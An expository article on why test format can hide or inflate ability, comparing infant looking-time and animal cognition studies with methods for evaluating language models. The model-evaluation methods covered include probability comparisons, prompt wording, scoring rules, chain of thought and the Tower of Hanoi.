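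Younger children did no better in *Eighteen-month-olds’ memory interference and distraction in a modified A-not-B task*. Only 7 of 22 looked first where a mistaken person would be expected to search. The study found no relationship between where the children looked and their memory problems in a version of Piaget's search task, but with so few children it could have missed a moderate one.

### A knowing bear and an ignorant bear

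ManyBabies2, an international consortium that includes both supporters and critics of the early findings, began with a simpler question than false belief. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) tested whether people look differently depending on whether an agent knows something or not. The sample included 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months.

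Zimmer (2025), in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, includes the study's full manuscript. In the cartoons, a bear chases another animal through a Y-shaped tunnel with a box at each exit. The other animal hides in one box and then moves to the other. In one version the bear sees all of this, and in the other it leaves before the animal comes out of the tunnel and returns when the animal is already in the second box. The bear then enters the tunnel, and a camera records which exit the viewer watches. In the last practice cartoon, when the bear knew where to go, toddlers spent about 62% of their looking time on the correct exit and adults about 76%. The films therefore did prompt toddlers to predict, which the original experiment had trouble doing.

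In the first test cartoon, adults spent about 58% of their looking time on the exit by the hidden animal when the bear knew where it was, and 38% when the bear didn't. Toddlers spent an estimated 56% and 66%, the reverse of the pattern the researchers had predicted. The reversal was clear in looking time but weaker in first looks.

The adults' 38% is also odd, because an ignorant bear could go either way. The adults may have expected an ignorant bear to make a mistake. Some psychologists think four-year-olds use this rule to pass the false-belief task. Toddlers may have been watching for the hidden animal. In *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory*, 18-month-olds looked towards a hidden object's real location before the experimenters revealed it, whatever another person believed. This might explain why toddlers favoured the hidden animal's exit in both conditions,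 but not why they did so more when the bear was ignorant.

ManyBabies2 tested knowledge and ignorance, so it provides no direct evidence about whether toddlers understand false beliefs. It leaves open whether the toddlers lacked the competence or the task hid it. The researchers designed the cartoons to match a later experiment on false belief, and they acknowledge that simpler ones might suit toddlers better.

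### Do early looks predict later answers?

Poulin-Dubois and colleagues tested infants at 14 or 18 months with their copy of Onishi and Baillargeon's looking task, then gave the same children question-based false-belief tasks at four or five years. They found no relationship between the infants' looking times and their later scores. Only 47 infants had completed the looking task, so the study could have missed a weak relationship.

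Other studies are more encouraging. In *Developmental pathways for social understanding*, the looking times of 45 children at 10 to 12 months predicted their understanding of false belief at four, though the infant task tested social understanding more generally. Thoermer and colleagues did show a false-belief film to 18-month-olds. The results predicted whether the children could say at four where a mistaken person would search, but not whether they could say what someone would wrongly expect to find in a box. In the later follow-up of toddlers who took the Emma task, the early results predicted success on the box question but not the search question. If both early tests measured one general understanding of belief, we would expect each to predict both later tests.

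### What chimpanzees know about seeing

Animal researchers have also had to decide whether a failure reflects a lack of understanding or an unsuitable test. Daniel Povinelli and Timothy Eddy (1996) trained young chimpanzees to beg for food by reaching towards a person, then let them choose between two people, only one of whom could see them. The chimpanzees chose correctly when one person faced them and the other had turned away. But they begged just as readily from someone with a bucket over her head as from someone holding one beside her head, and from someone with a blindfold over her eyes as from someone with one over her mouth. Their choices improved with practice, which could mean they had learned to look for a visible face. Povinelli and Eddy doubted that the chimpanzees understood seeing as a mental state.

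Begging from people may have been a poor test of whether chimpanzees know what others can see. Chimpanzees in the wild compete for food much more than they ask for it, and they have little reason to work out which of two helpful humans can see them. Brian Hare, Josep Call, Bryan Agnetta and Michael Tomasello (2000) therefore tested them in competition. They put a low-ranking and a high-ranking chimpanzee on opposite sides of a room containing two pieces of food. The high-ranking animal would normally take any food it could see. Both animals could see one piece, but a barrier hid the other from the high-ranking one. The low-ranking chimpanzees went more often for the piece their rival couldn't see.

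They had no such preference when the barrier was transparent, so they weren't just choosing food beside a barrier. In some trials they also got a head start and had to choose before their rival moved, so they couldn't simply react to its movements. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli later failed to reproduce the result. Bräuer, Call and Tomasello then reproduced it in 2007 and argued that the pieces of food had to be far enough apart for the choice to matter, so the contradictory results may have come from the layout of the room.

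Povinelli objected that a chimpanzee could succeed with a rule about behaviour, such as avoiding food that a rival has faced. To test for such a rule, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues (2019) used a barrier that looked solid from a distance. Some apes had learned from their own experience that they could see through it up close, and others had learned that they couldn't. All the apes then watched a film of a person standing behind the barrier while someone moved an object. Only the apes that had learned the barrier was opaque tended to look where the person would wrongly expect the object to be. Both groups saw the same behaviour, so a rule about behaviour alone can't explain the difference.

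This is good evidence that apes use their own experience to predict what someone else can see. But the study measured anticipatory looks in a few dozen apes, and similar findings with toddlers have been hard to replicate. Kampis and colleagues rightly say that the failures with two-year-olds don't cancel out the positive results with other species, but those failures are a reason to want larger studies of apes. The competition experiments are stronger evidence that chimpanzees take account of what others can see, because they don't depend on anticipatory looks, though they don't show that chimpanzees understand false beliefs.

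### The mirror test

Gordon Gallup devised the mirror test in 1970 to find out whether animals recognise themselves. He gave chimpanzees a mirror for ten days, and after a while they began using it to inspect parts of their bodies they couldn't otherwise see. He then anaesthetised them and put odourless dye on an eyebrow and an ear. When they woke, they touched the marks much more often with the mirror there than without it. Chimpanzees that had never used a mirror didn't do this, and neither did the monkeys he tested.

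An animal that fails the mirror test may not recognise itself, but it may also fail for other reasons. Gorillas tend to avoid eye contact, which can be a threat, so they may not study the face in the mirror. Dogs rely heavily on smell. An animal may also recognise itself and see the mark, but not care about it. Tanya Broesch and colleagues (2011) gave a version of the test to 82 Kenyan children aged 18 to 72 months. Hardly any touched or removed the mark, although North American children usually do so by age two. It is hard to believe that Kenyan six-year-olds have no concept of themselves. They may have been unsure what the adults wanted, or whether they were allowed to remove the mark.

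The kind of mark matters for other animals too. Masanori Kohda and colleagues reported that cleaner wrasse, small fish that eat parasites off other fish, scraped their throats after seeing a brown mark there in a mirror. They didn't when the mark was green or blue. A brown spot looks like a parasite, so the fish had a reason to remove it.

The meaning of a pass is also open to dispute. In 1981 Robert Epstein, Robert Lanza and B. F. Skinner trained pigeons to peck at dots on their own bodies and, separately, to use a mirror to find dots elsewhere. The pigeons then pecked at a dot on their own bodies that they could see only in the mirror. They passed a version of the mirror test, but after so much training in the parts of the task, their success is weak evidence that pigeons have an idea of themselves. A chimpanzee that begins to examine its own teeth in a mirror without training is much better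 evidence.

### Clever Hans

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Hans seemed to do arithmetic. When his owner, a retired schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten, asked for the sum of two numbers, Hans tapped out the answer with a hoof. Hans also seemed able to read and tell the time. Von Osten charged no admission and let strangers question the horse in his absence. A commission that investigated in 1904 found no sign of trickery.

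The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied what the questioner knew. Hans was nearly always right when the questioner knew the answer, and nearly always wrong when the questioner didn't know it or Hans couldn't see the questioner. Pfungst discovered that people leaned forward slightly after asking a question, to watch the hoof, and Hans started tapping. At the correct number they relaxed and raised their heads a little, often by less than two millimetres, and he stopped. The questioners didn't know they were doing this. Pfungst later played the part of the horse, tapping with his hand while other people thought of numbers, and could usually tell from their movements when to stop.

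Hans's impressive ability was reading people's posture, not doing arithmetic. Questioners gave the signals unknowingly, so even honest ones could be misled, and asking him more sums would only have produced more correct answers. The mistake came to light in a condition where arithmetic and the cue would lead to different results. Experimenters who test infants now take the same precaution. In the two-lab replication, parents held their children on their laps but closed their eyes or wore opaque glasses so they couldn't signal where to look.

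### What is gained and lost without a direct answer

The main advantage of tests that ask no question is that researchers can use them with subjects who can't understand or answer one. Looking times are hard to interpret in the youngest infants, but brain scans can provide evidence that doesn't depend on how long an infant looks. The Los Angeles Times' *2-month-olds see the world in a more complex way than scientists thought* (2026) describes scans of 130 two-month-olds who saw pictures from a dozen categories, such as animals and trees. Their brain activity differed between categories, whereas earlier looking experiments had found such distinctions only from three or four months of age.

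But the researcher also learns less from these tests about what the infant knows. If an infant's brain responds differently to pictures of a cat and a chair, it distinguishes the pictures, but perhaps only by shape or texture, and the infant may not know that cats are alive. A tester can ask a four-year-old to explain a surprising answer, but has to run another experiment to interpret an infant's look.

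The researcher also loses control over what the test-taker thinks about. Asking where Sally will look directs a child's attention to Sally, whereas someone watching a film may think about the ball, the bear or nothing in particular. Woo (2022), in *Toddlers social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, points out that even adults rarely have a reason to care what a stranger believes when the stranger is only looking for an object. Viewers may therefore fail such a test only because they weren't interested.

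Indirect signs also don't reliably show which individuals have an ability. A child who looks at one of two exits at random will pick the correct one in at least four of six films about a third of the time. Averages from hundreds of children can reveal a small difference between conditions, but a teacher or doctor who needs to know what one child understands can't rely on a few looks.

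## Asking a language model and reading its probabilities

Unlike an infant, a language model can answer questions, but a tester can also ignore its answers and compare the probabilities it assigns to different texts. Linguists using these two methods have reached opposite conclusions about whether the same models know English grammar.

### Two tests with one pair of sentences

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ only in the point of grammar a linguist wants to test. One pair that Hu and Frank used is "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs".

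One test compares the probabilities of the two sentences. Both begin with the same four words, so the comparison depends on what follows. Suppose a model gives "chair" a probability of 0.004 and "chairs" a probability of 0.0001, and the full stop is equally likely after either word. The grammatical sentence is then 40 times as probable as the ungrammatical one, so the model passes.

The other test is a metalinguistic prompt. Hu and Frank numbered the two sentences, asked which was "more grammatically correct in English", and told the model to answer 1 or 2. They compared the probabilities of those two digits as the next token, then repeated the question with the sentences in the opposite order. A model that favours "1" in both orders is right once and wrong once, so it scores 50% even if it assigns "that chair" a far higher probability than "that chairs" in ordinary text.

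To pass the second test, a model has to connect the phrase "grammatically correct" with the difference between the sentences, and then match the better sentence to its number. Most fluent English speakers can do this, but a linguist would not count it as part of knowing that "that" takes a singular noun.

The probability a language model assigns to a sentence depends on its grammar, but also on its length, how common its words are and whether it describes something likely. A correct sentence about a rare beetle may be less probable than a short ungrammatical one about a dog. Linguists therefore compare pairs of sentences that match in everything except grammar. This shows which sentence the model gives a higher probability, but not whether it would classify either one as ungrammatical.

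### Opposite verdicts on the same models

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, used the question method to test ChatGPT and two versions of OpenAI's earlier GPT-3 (davinci2 and davinci3). Their 80 sentences covered eight points of grammar, and half were ungrammatical. They presented one sentence at a time and asked ten times whether it was grammatically correct.

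The models were right 57% of the time and answered yes 75% of the time, which means they accepted about 82% of the grammatical sentences and two thirds of the ungrammatical ones. They changed their answer from one repetition to the next about a fifth of the time. Eighty native speakers who judged the same sentences were far better at rejecting the ungrammatical ones and became more consistent with repetition. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned the rules of grammar.

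They anticipated the objection that the models might not have understood the question. They first answer that these systems usually warn the user when they can't do something, and no warnings appeared. This is weak, since nothing would prompt a warning from a model that had misread the question. They argue more convincingly that if critics can dismiss any test that works for people as unsuitable for machines, nobody can ever disprove the claim that language models have human-like language abilities.

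Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, reused the sentences but paired each with one that differed only in the relevant point of grammar, then compared the probabilities the models gave to the two. The models favoured the grammatical sentence nearly every time on seven of the eight points. The exception was centre embedding, in which one clause sits inside another, as in "the trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired won". People did badly on those sentences too, getting 47% correct.

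People were also more likely to accept a sentence the higher the probability a model gave it relative to its partner, with a correlation of about 0.7 for both davinci2 and davinci3. Some of the supposed human errors look like real differences in usage. For example, 43% of participants accepted "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which Dentella and colleagues had classed as ungrammatical.

Hu and colleagues also noticed that people had to press one key for "correct" and another for "not correct", whereas the models could reply in any form and the researchers interpreted the replies. When Hu and colleagues gave four models the two-key instruction, the bias towards yes disappeared in all but davinci2. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than people under the original marking scheme, but davinci2 and davinci3 stayed near chance.

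Better instructions removed davinci3's bias towards answering yes but didn't make it more accurate, so bias can't be the whole reason it failed. Yet its probabilities distinguished the same sentences from their ungrammatical partners. It seems to have been unable to use what it had learned about English to answer questions about it. GPT-4 could, so a question that is a reasonable test of GPT-4's grammar can be a poor test of davinci3's.

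In *Reply to Hu et al* (Leivada, Günther and Dentella, 2024), the original team objected that their critics had replaced an absolute judgement about one sentence with a relative judgement about two. A person who hears a single odd sentence must decide whether it breaks a rule, while someone who hears two only has to decide which sounds worse. The people in the experiment had the harder task, so the models' near-perfect scores on pairs don't show that they matched them. But those scores do count against the stronger claim that the models are insensitive to the difference between grammatical and ungrammatical English. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a review of this research, likewise concludes that the negative results need strong qualification.

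### The demand gap

Hu and Frank took the mismatch between methods as given and asked whether it is worse for weaker models. Extra demands seem to reduce young children's performance more than older children's, and they might affect small models more than large ones. Hu and Frank tested 13 base models, which developers have trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions. The models came from five families and had 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training.

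The experiment compared a more demanding test with a less demanding one for each of four abilities:

| Ability | More demanding test | Less demanding test | Did the gap shrink as models grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Write the missing digits | Rank a list of possible answers | Yes (p = 0.009) |
| Reflective reasoning | Write the answer | Rank the correct answer against a tempting one | Not reliably |
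| Word prediction | Answer a question about which word comes next | Read the probability of the word itself | Yes (p = 0.005) |
| Grammar | Answer a question about which sentence is better | Compare the sentences' probabilities | Yes (p = 0.046) |

Here *p* is the chance of seeing a pattern at least this strong if size made no difference to the gap.

The analogy items were grids of digits, such as this one:

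5 9 3, 8 9 2, 1 9 7

8 4 7, 1 4 3, 5 4 2

1 2 2, 5 2 7, ?

The middle digit of each group stays the same within a row, while the first and last digits rotate through fixed sets, so the answer is 8 2 3. The model had to write those digits in the production version, but in the forced-choice version it only had to give them a higher probability than the other listed answers.

Each reflective item has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. For example, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. Many people say the coat costs $3, but then the chair would cost $13 by itself. The coat costs $1.50.

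Hu and Frank measured the demand gap in log odds. The odds of a correct answer are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, so a score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds on the less demanding test minus the same figure for the more demanding one:

gap = ln(*L* ÷ (1 − *L*)) − ln(*H* ÷ (1 − *H*))

where *L* is the score on the low-demand test and *H* the score on the high-demand test. Suppose that a small model scores 80% and 50%. Its gap is ln 4 − ln 1 = 1.39. If a larger model scores 95% and 90%, its gap is ln 19 − ln 9 = 0.75. The gap has shrunk, though by less than the fall from 30 percentage points to 5 might suggest. Log odds make this adjustment because five points mean more near the top of the scale. Going from 90% to 95% halves the errors, whereas going from 50% to 55% removes only a tenth of them and is worth just 0.20.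 For word prediction, which had no right-or-wrong score, the gap was the difference between the two log probabilities of the correct word.

Models generally scored higher on the low-demand tests. Hu and Frank also examined one model, OLMo 7B, at ten stages of its training, and its ability at analogies and word prediction showed up earlier on the low-demand tests. An engineer who checked only the written answers would have concluded that the model acquired these abilities later than it did.

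The gap stayed roughly flat as model size increased across the five Pythia models, which had trained on about a tenth as much text as most of the other models. The same was true of the OLMo models in the grammar test. Models of every size in both families scored close to 50% when asked which sentence was better. Even the larger ones may have been too weak to handle the question.

### What guessing adds to the gap

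Forced choice can also produce higher scores than production for a reason unrelated to task demands, because a model is far more likely to pick the right option by luck than to write "8 2 3" by luck.

Suppose a small model can solve 10% of a set of problems and a large one 80%, and neither has difficulty writing its answers. They score 10% and 80% in production. When they choose between two options, each also gets half of the remaining problems right by chance, which raises the scores to 55% and 90%. The gap between the two formats, in log odds, is then 2.40 for the small model and 0.81 for the large one. Hu and Frank predicted this pattern, but task demands play no part in this example.

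A tester can correct for guessing. If there are *k* options, the corrected score is

(score − 1/*k*) ÷ (1 − 1/*k*)

which turns 55% back into 10% and 90% back into 80%, and both gaps disappear. Hu and Frank's analysis includes no such correction. Their results for analogies may therefore combine a real demand gap with the effect of lucky choices, and the published scores can't separate the two.

The reflective problems show how forced choice can credit a model with an ability it lacks. Small models slightly favoured the correct answer over the tempting one, while the larger models strongly favoured the tempting one. This made the small models look better at resisting a hasty answer, but they gave much higher probabilities to atypical answers that were neither correct nor tempting, which the forced choice left out. A model that can't estimate the coat's price won't favour the tempting answer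 of $3, and it can outscore a larger model for that reason alone.

Guessing affects the comparison between questions and probabilities much less. Both grammar tests have two options, so luck helps equally in each, and the word-prediction test doesn't count right answers. This comparison therefore gives better grounds for thinking that task demands hurt small models more. But the grammar result only just reaches the usual standard of significance, and the low-demand word-prediction test is exactly what the models were trained to do. The evidence is strong that a question can hide what a base model has learned, but the evidence that this happens more in smaller models is weaker than three positive results out of four would suggest.

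Forced choice isn't always the less demanding test. Hu and Frank mention a 2024 study by Peter West and colleagues in which models did better at producing answers than at choosing them. They suggest that the wrong options in West's study may have been designed to be hard to tell from the right ones. Such a test measures how well a model rejects misleading options as well as what it knows.

### Instructions and examples

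In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues compared people and language models on nested sentences such as "The keys that the man near the shelves holds are rusty". Here "holds" must agree with "man", not "shelves", and "are" must agree with "keys", several words earlier. People did better than the models on the hardest sentences.

According to Millière and Rathkopf, Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people and the models had taken different tests. The people had received detailed instructions, training and feedback before they began, while the models had been given no indication of what the task was. When Lampinen made up for this by putting a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen.

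The new result removes the evidence for human superiority, but it doesn't show what the examples did. They may have made clear to the models which kind of continuation the researchers wanted, much as practice questions seem to prepare toddlers for a test question, or they may have supplied a pattern to copy. A handful of sentences probably didn't teach the models English agreement from nothing. The people's training could also have had either effect, which is the main reason to give both groups similar help. If researchers help only one group, they can't tell whether the difference in scores comes from the ability or from the help.

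### Reluctance to commit

A model can also lose marks by being more cautious than the marking scheme allows. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (James Strachan and colleagues, 2024) used stories about a faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. In a typical story, a woman tells her friend that the friend's curtains are horrible, unaware that they are new. The tester asks whether the woman knew the curtains were new, and the correct answer is no.

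GPT-4 did poorly on this test, although it did well on false beliefs and hints. It tended to reply that the story didn't give enough information to tell whether the speaker knew. When Strachan's team asked instead which was more likely, that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered correctly. It had drawn the right inference but had not stated it as fact. The cautious reply is arguably more accurate, since the story doesn't include what the speaker knew. People answer "no" because they take the question to be about what probably happened.

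The original question underrated one model but overrated another, LLaMA2-70B, which had scored higher than people on it. The speaker in a faux pas story never knows the fact that makes the remark hurtful, so a model that always answers "she didn't know" gets full marks. When the team varied how likely it was that the speaker knew, they found that LLaMA2's advantage was illusory, and they suspected that the model was biased towards saying people didn't know.

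### Rewording the question

Developers have long since replaced the models used in these experiments, and some of the methods are hard to apply to today's leading commercial models. Hu and Frank could not include models available only as an online service, because their tests required the probability of every token. Testers usually have to ask such models questions, so it matters how much the wording affects the answers.

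Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, tested more than twenty models, most of them from 2024 or later, on six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). They used one model to reword each question in several ways and other models to check that the meaning had stayed the same. Human annotators agreed with those checks on 97 to 98% of a sample.

For each question, the researchers recorded whether a model was right under every wording, some wordings or none. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the typical model's result depended on the wording for 55% of the questions. This share was 37% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 20 to 24% on two mathematics tests and a test of using software tools. It was only 6% on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, because the models failed most of those questions under every wording.

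Some of this variation might be random, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt. To check, Faghih and colleagues asked four models the same question repeatedly and compared the results with those from different wordings. Rewording changed the outcome more often than repeating the same wording did in 11 of 12 comparisons. On TruthfulQA, for example, two answers from the model Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 7% of the time when the wording was the same and 17% of the time when it was different.

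Two models with the same average accuracy across wordings can still suit different uses. Suppose one model answers 60% of questions correctly under every wording and the rest under none, while another answers every question correctly under 60% of wordings. Both average 60%. If a user tries five wordings chosen at random, the first model will be right at least once on 60% of questions, and the second on 1 − 0.4⁵ = 99%. The first will be right all five times on 60% of questions, and the second on only 0.6⁵ = 8%. The two models are equally good for a single reply, but the second is better for someone who can check answers and try again, and the first is better for someone who needs every one of several replies to be right.

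Real models differ in the same way, though usually by less. In about half of 118 pairs of models with nearly equal averages, the two measures ranked the models in opposite orders. Both differences exceeded two percentage points in only 11 of those pairs.

A model that gets a multiple-choice question right under at least one wording doesn't necessarily know the answer. If it guessed afresh among four options for each of seven wordings, it would be right at least once 87% of the time. The standard wording can also mislead. On about 15% of TruthfulQA questions and 11% of MMLU questions, the typical model's result under the standard wording was the opposite of its result under most wordings. These included both questions that the model usually got right and questions that it usually got wrong.

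These errors largely cancel out in a total score. The models ranked in almost the same order by official score as by average score over all wordings. Faghih's results are a good reason to distrust a single answer, or a difference of two or three points between models, but they are not evidence that benchmarks greatly underrate models overall.

### Size and stated confidence

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) found no reliable sign that larger models are less sensitive to the wording of a prompt. Lower sensitivity might be expected if larger models handle task demands better. The study tested ten instruction-following models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters and measured the difference between each model's best and worst scores under four versions of a prompt. On a test of whether film reviews are positive or negative, the difference was 8 percentage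 points for Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and 50 points for Mistral-7B, which is nearly twice the size.

Hu and Frank compared two kinds of test, not several wordings of one, so this result doesn't contradict theirs. It also provides little evidence about the effect of size, because the ten small models came from different developers and differ in training as well as size. But it means that a tester shouldn't assume a larger model needs less care with the prompt.

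Karmakar and Chatterjee also found that the confidence a model states still differs from the probability it gives its answer. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, five of their models answered between 16 and 29% of questions correctly. The researchers asked the models how confident they were, and separately measured the probability that each model gave to the letter it chose. The stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than the accuracy, and 25 to 60 points higher than the average probability of the chosen letter. The probabilities were also too high, but much closer to the accuracy. On easier tests, the stated confidence was often no worse a guide than the probabilities.

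### When the scoring rule misses the answer

Most large evaluations use software to mark answers, and it can mark a correct answer as wrong. Karmakar and Chatterjee show this with ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, most with four options. Their program marked each reply by its first character. Five models averaged 80% under four ordinary prompts, but 14% under a prompt that asked them to reason before answering.

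Four of the five models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that something other than ignorance lowered their scores. The replies now began with words such as "The" or "Let", and the program marked them wrong before it reached the answer. When the researchers searched the same replies for a phrase such as "Final answer", the average score rose to 76%. It rose to 81% when they instead added "Final answer:" to the end of each reply and made the model choose a letter. The scoring rule therefore caused nearly all of the apparent collapse in ability.

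A scoring rule can also favour one model over another. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe several such mistakes of their own. They had fine-tuned existing models (trained them further on a limited set of examples) to reason in Greek. An early scoring program took the last option mentioned in a reply as the model's answer, so a model got no credit if it gave the right answer and then explained why the other options were wrong. This gave the fine-tuned models a false lead of almost 30 points on one test, because their replies were shorter.

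Another model, based on OpenAI's GPT-OSS, often reasoned to the end of a problem but left out the final line the instructions asked for. It scored 75% on mathematics overall and 92% on the problems where it wrote that line. The 92% may overstate its ability, since it may have written the line more often on easy problems. But the original model, before the Greek training, had scored 91%, so a large part of the apparent loss probably came from failing to follow the format rather than from weaker mathematics.

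Asking for only a letter also reversed a result that the researchers had taken as a sign that fine-tuning damaged common sense. All twelve of their fine-tuned versions had done worse than the original model on Greek common-sense questions, by 3.0 points. When the researchers repeated 300 of the questions in the letter-only format, the fine-tuned versions did better than the original by 1.7 points.

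On 300 questions, a lead of 1.7 points amounts to about five answers. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had also found that changing only the random starting point when retraining one model could move its overall score by 7.7 points. The new test therefore gives no good reason to think the fine-tuned models have better common sense than the original. This matters because the researchers' company releases these models. The test does undermine the claim that they had lost common sense, since a real loss should have shown up in the shorter answers too.

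The letter-only format did not help with the logic questions, which asked whether a statement was true, false or impossible to determine from the given facts. The original model's score fell to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing. A logic question can require several steps, and a model that has to reply with a single letter can't write them down, whereas a common-sense question may need little more than recognising the likelier ending to a story.

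## Room to work: intermediate steps, tools and the software around a model

When a test accepts only a single letter as an answer, a person can still take longer over a hard question, but a language model can't. It puts every token through the same fixed series of layers, whether it is finishing the phrase "once upon a" or solving a logic puzzle.

### Why an immediate answer is hard

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, a kind of neural network built in layers. Each layer combines the results of the layer below with information from earlier tokens and passes its own results up. Within a layer, the model can work on thousands of tokens at once. But a step that needs the result of another step has to happen in a later layer, and the number of layers is fixed.

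Suppose a prompt describes five cups, one with a ball under it, lists a series of swaps, and asks where the ball ends up. If the model can write down the ball's position after each swap, each new token requires only one small step. If it has to answer at once, it must process the whole list in one pass through its layers. It could do this by combining the swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. Eight swaps take three rounds of this, and a thousand take ten, so a long enough list will need more rounds than the model's layers can carry out.

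Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, calculated how much a transformer gains from writing intermediate steps:

| Written steps for an input of *n* tokens | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve, which probably excludes the cups |
| About log *n* | Little more, if anything |
| About *n* | Follow any process with a fixed number of possible states, such as the cups |
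| A power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³ | Any problem that a computer can solve in a number of steps that is a power of *n* |

The first row says "probably" because it depends on a conjecture that most experts believe but nobody has proved.

To prove the gains, Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token the transformer writes records what the machine wrote and which way it moved. For the next step, the transformer adds up the moves to find the machine's place on the tape, looks back for the last symbol written there, and writes another token. So with *t* written steps, a transformer can do anything a Turing machine can do in *t* steps. They also prove that, leaving aside small factors, *t* written steps can't achieve more than a Turing machine could in *t*² + *n*²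 steps, where *n* is the length of the input.

These theorems describe what some transformer could do with ideal parameters, not what any trained model has learned. The limits also apply to inputs of unlimited length, so they don't prove that a particular exam question is too hard to answer without intermediate steps. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results still place transformers without a chain of thought in the most restricted class.

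Developers now train reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Andrea Gregor de Varda, a researcher at MIT, told MIT News that performance became much stronger once people realised that models needed more space for their computations. If competence means what a system can do under ideal conditions, those conditions should include room to write, just as they include paper for a person doing long division.

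### More computation without more words

A chain of thought gives a model more computation and also puts the problem into words, and either could explain why it helps. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduces a model that can do more computation without writing anything. It has eight layers and can repeat the middle four as often as the user chooses. With *r* repetitions, the input passes through 2 + 4*r* + 2 layers.

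| Repetitions | Layers passed through | Easy science questions (guessing: 25%) | WinoGrande (guessing: 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 34.9% | 49.4% |
| 4 | 20 | 57.2% | 55.2% |
| 8 | 36 | 66.1% | 55.6% |
| 16 | 68 | 68.4% | 57.8% |
| 32 | 132 | 69.9% | 59.4% |

WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell which of two things a word refers to, as in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". The model scored ten points higher with 32 repetitions than with one, so at least one item in ten must have changed from wrong to right, though the questions, parameters and scoring were the same. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model solved none with one repetition and 35 to 42% with 32, depending on how strictly the researchers marked the answers.

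The scores for one repetition exaggerate the benefit of repetition, because the model was trained with an average of about 32. A fairer comparison is with a twin that Geiping and colleagues trained on the same text to pass through its layers only once. Early in training, the twin solved 1.8% of the GSM8K problems and the repeating model solved 9.0%. On WinoGrande their scores were nearly the same, at 51.8% and 52.9%. More computation seems to help most when a problem has several steps.

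Repetition also stops helping at some point. On a set of harder science questions, the score levelled off after 8 to 12 repetitions when the prompt contained only the question. With one worked example it levelled off at about 20, and with 25 to 50 examples at about 32. The model could use more computation when the prompt contained more examples.

### Counting through a scrambled alphabet

Lewis and Mitchell attributed models' failures on letter puzzles to a lack of analogical ability, while Webb and colleagues attributed them to trouble with counting. The dispute is partly about a step that is hard for a transformer to do without writing out its working. In an invented example, the alphabet is shuffled to R D S K P M W H. If R D S becomes R D P, what does K P M become? The last letter has moved two places along, from S past K to P. Moving M two places along gives H, so the answer is K P H.

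A solver can miss the rule, or see it but lose their place in the list. The ordinary alphabet would hide trouble with counting, because a model has read "M, N, O" so often that it doesn't need to count.

Webb and colleagues tested their explanation by giving the shuffled puzzles to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short programs. A program can find the position of M, add two and return the letter at the new position. With this help, GPT-4 solved the puzzles about as well as people did.

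A program that looks up positions doesn't supply the rule that the last letter should move two places. GPT-4 had to work that out and put it in the code, so its success is good evidence that it could infer the rule. How much of the improvement came from the tool is less clear, because Webb and colleagues also used a more recent version of GPT-4, and comparing its scores with an older version's would mix the effects of the two changes.

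Lewis and Mitchell can still fairly say that people solve these puzzles without a computer. Letting a model use the program is a fair way to test whether it can form analogies with unfamiliar symbols, but not whether it is as flexible as a person working without help.

### The Tower of Hanoi

A much more public argument began in June 2025, when Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on four puzzles that they could make steadily harder. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks stands on one of three pegs, with the largest disk at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

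To move *n* disks, the player moves all but the largest out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the others back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves:

| Disks | Moves |
|---|---|
| 3 | 7 |
| 7 | 127 |
| 8 | 255 |
| 10 | 1,023 |
| 13 | 8,191 |
| 15 | 32,767 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 |

The models had to list every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong. They did well with a few disks, but by about ten they failed every time. They also wrote less reasoning on the hardest puzzles, although they had tokens left. They still failed when the prompt gave them the method. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning breaks down beyond a certain complexity.

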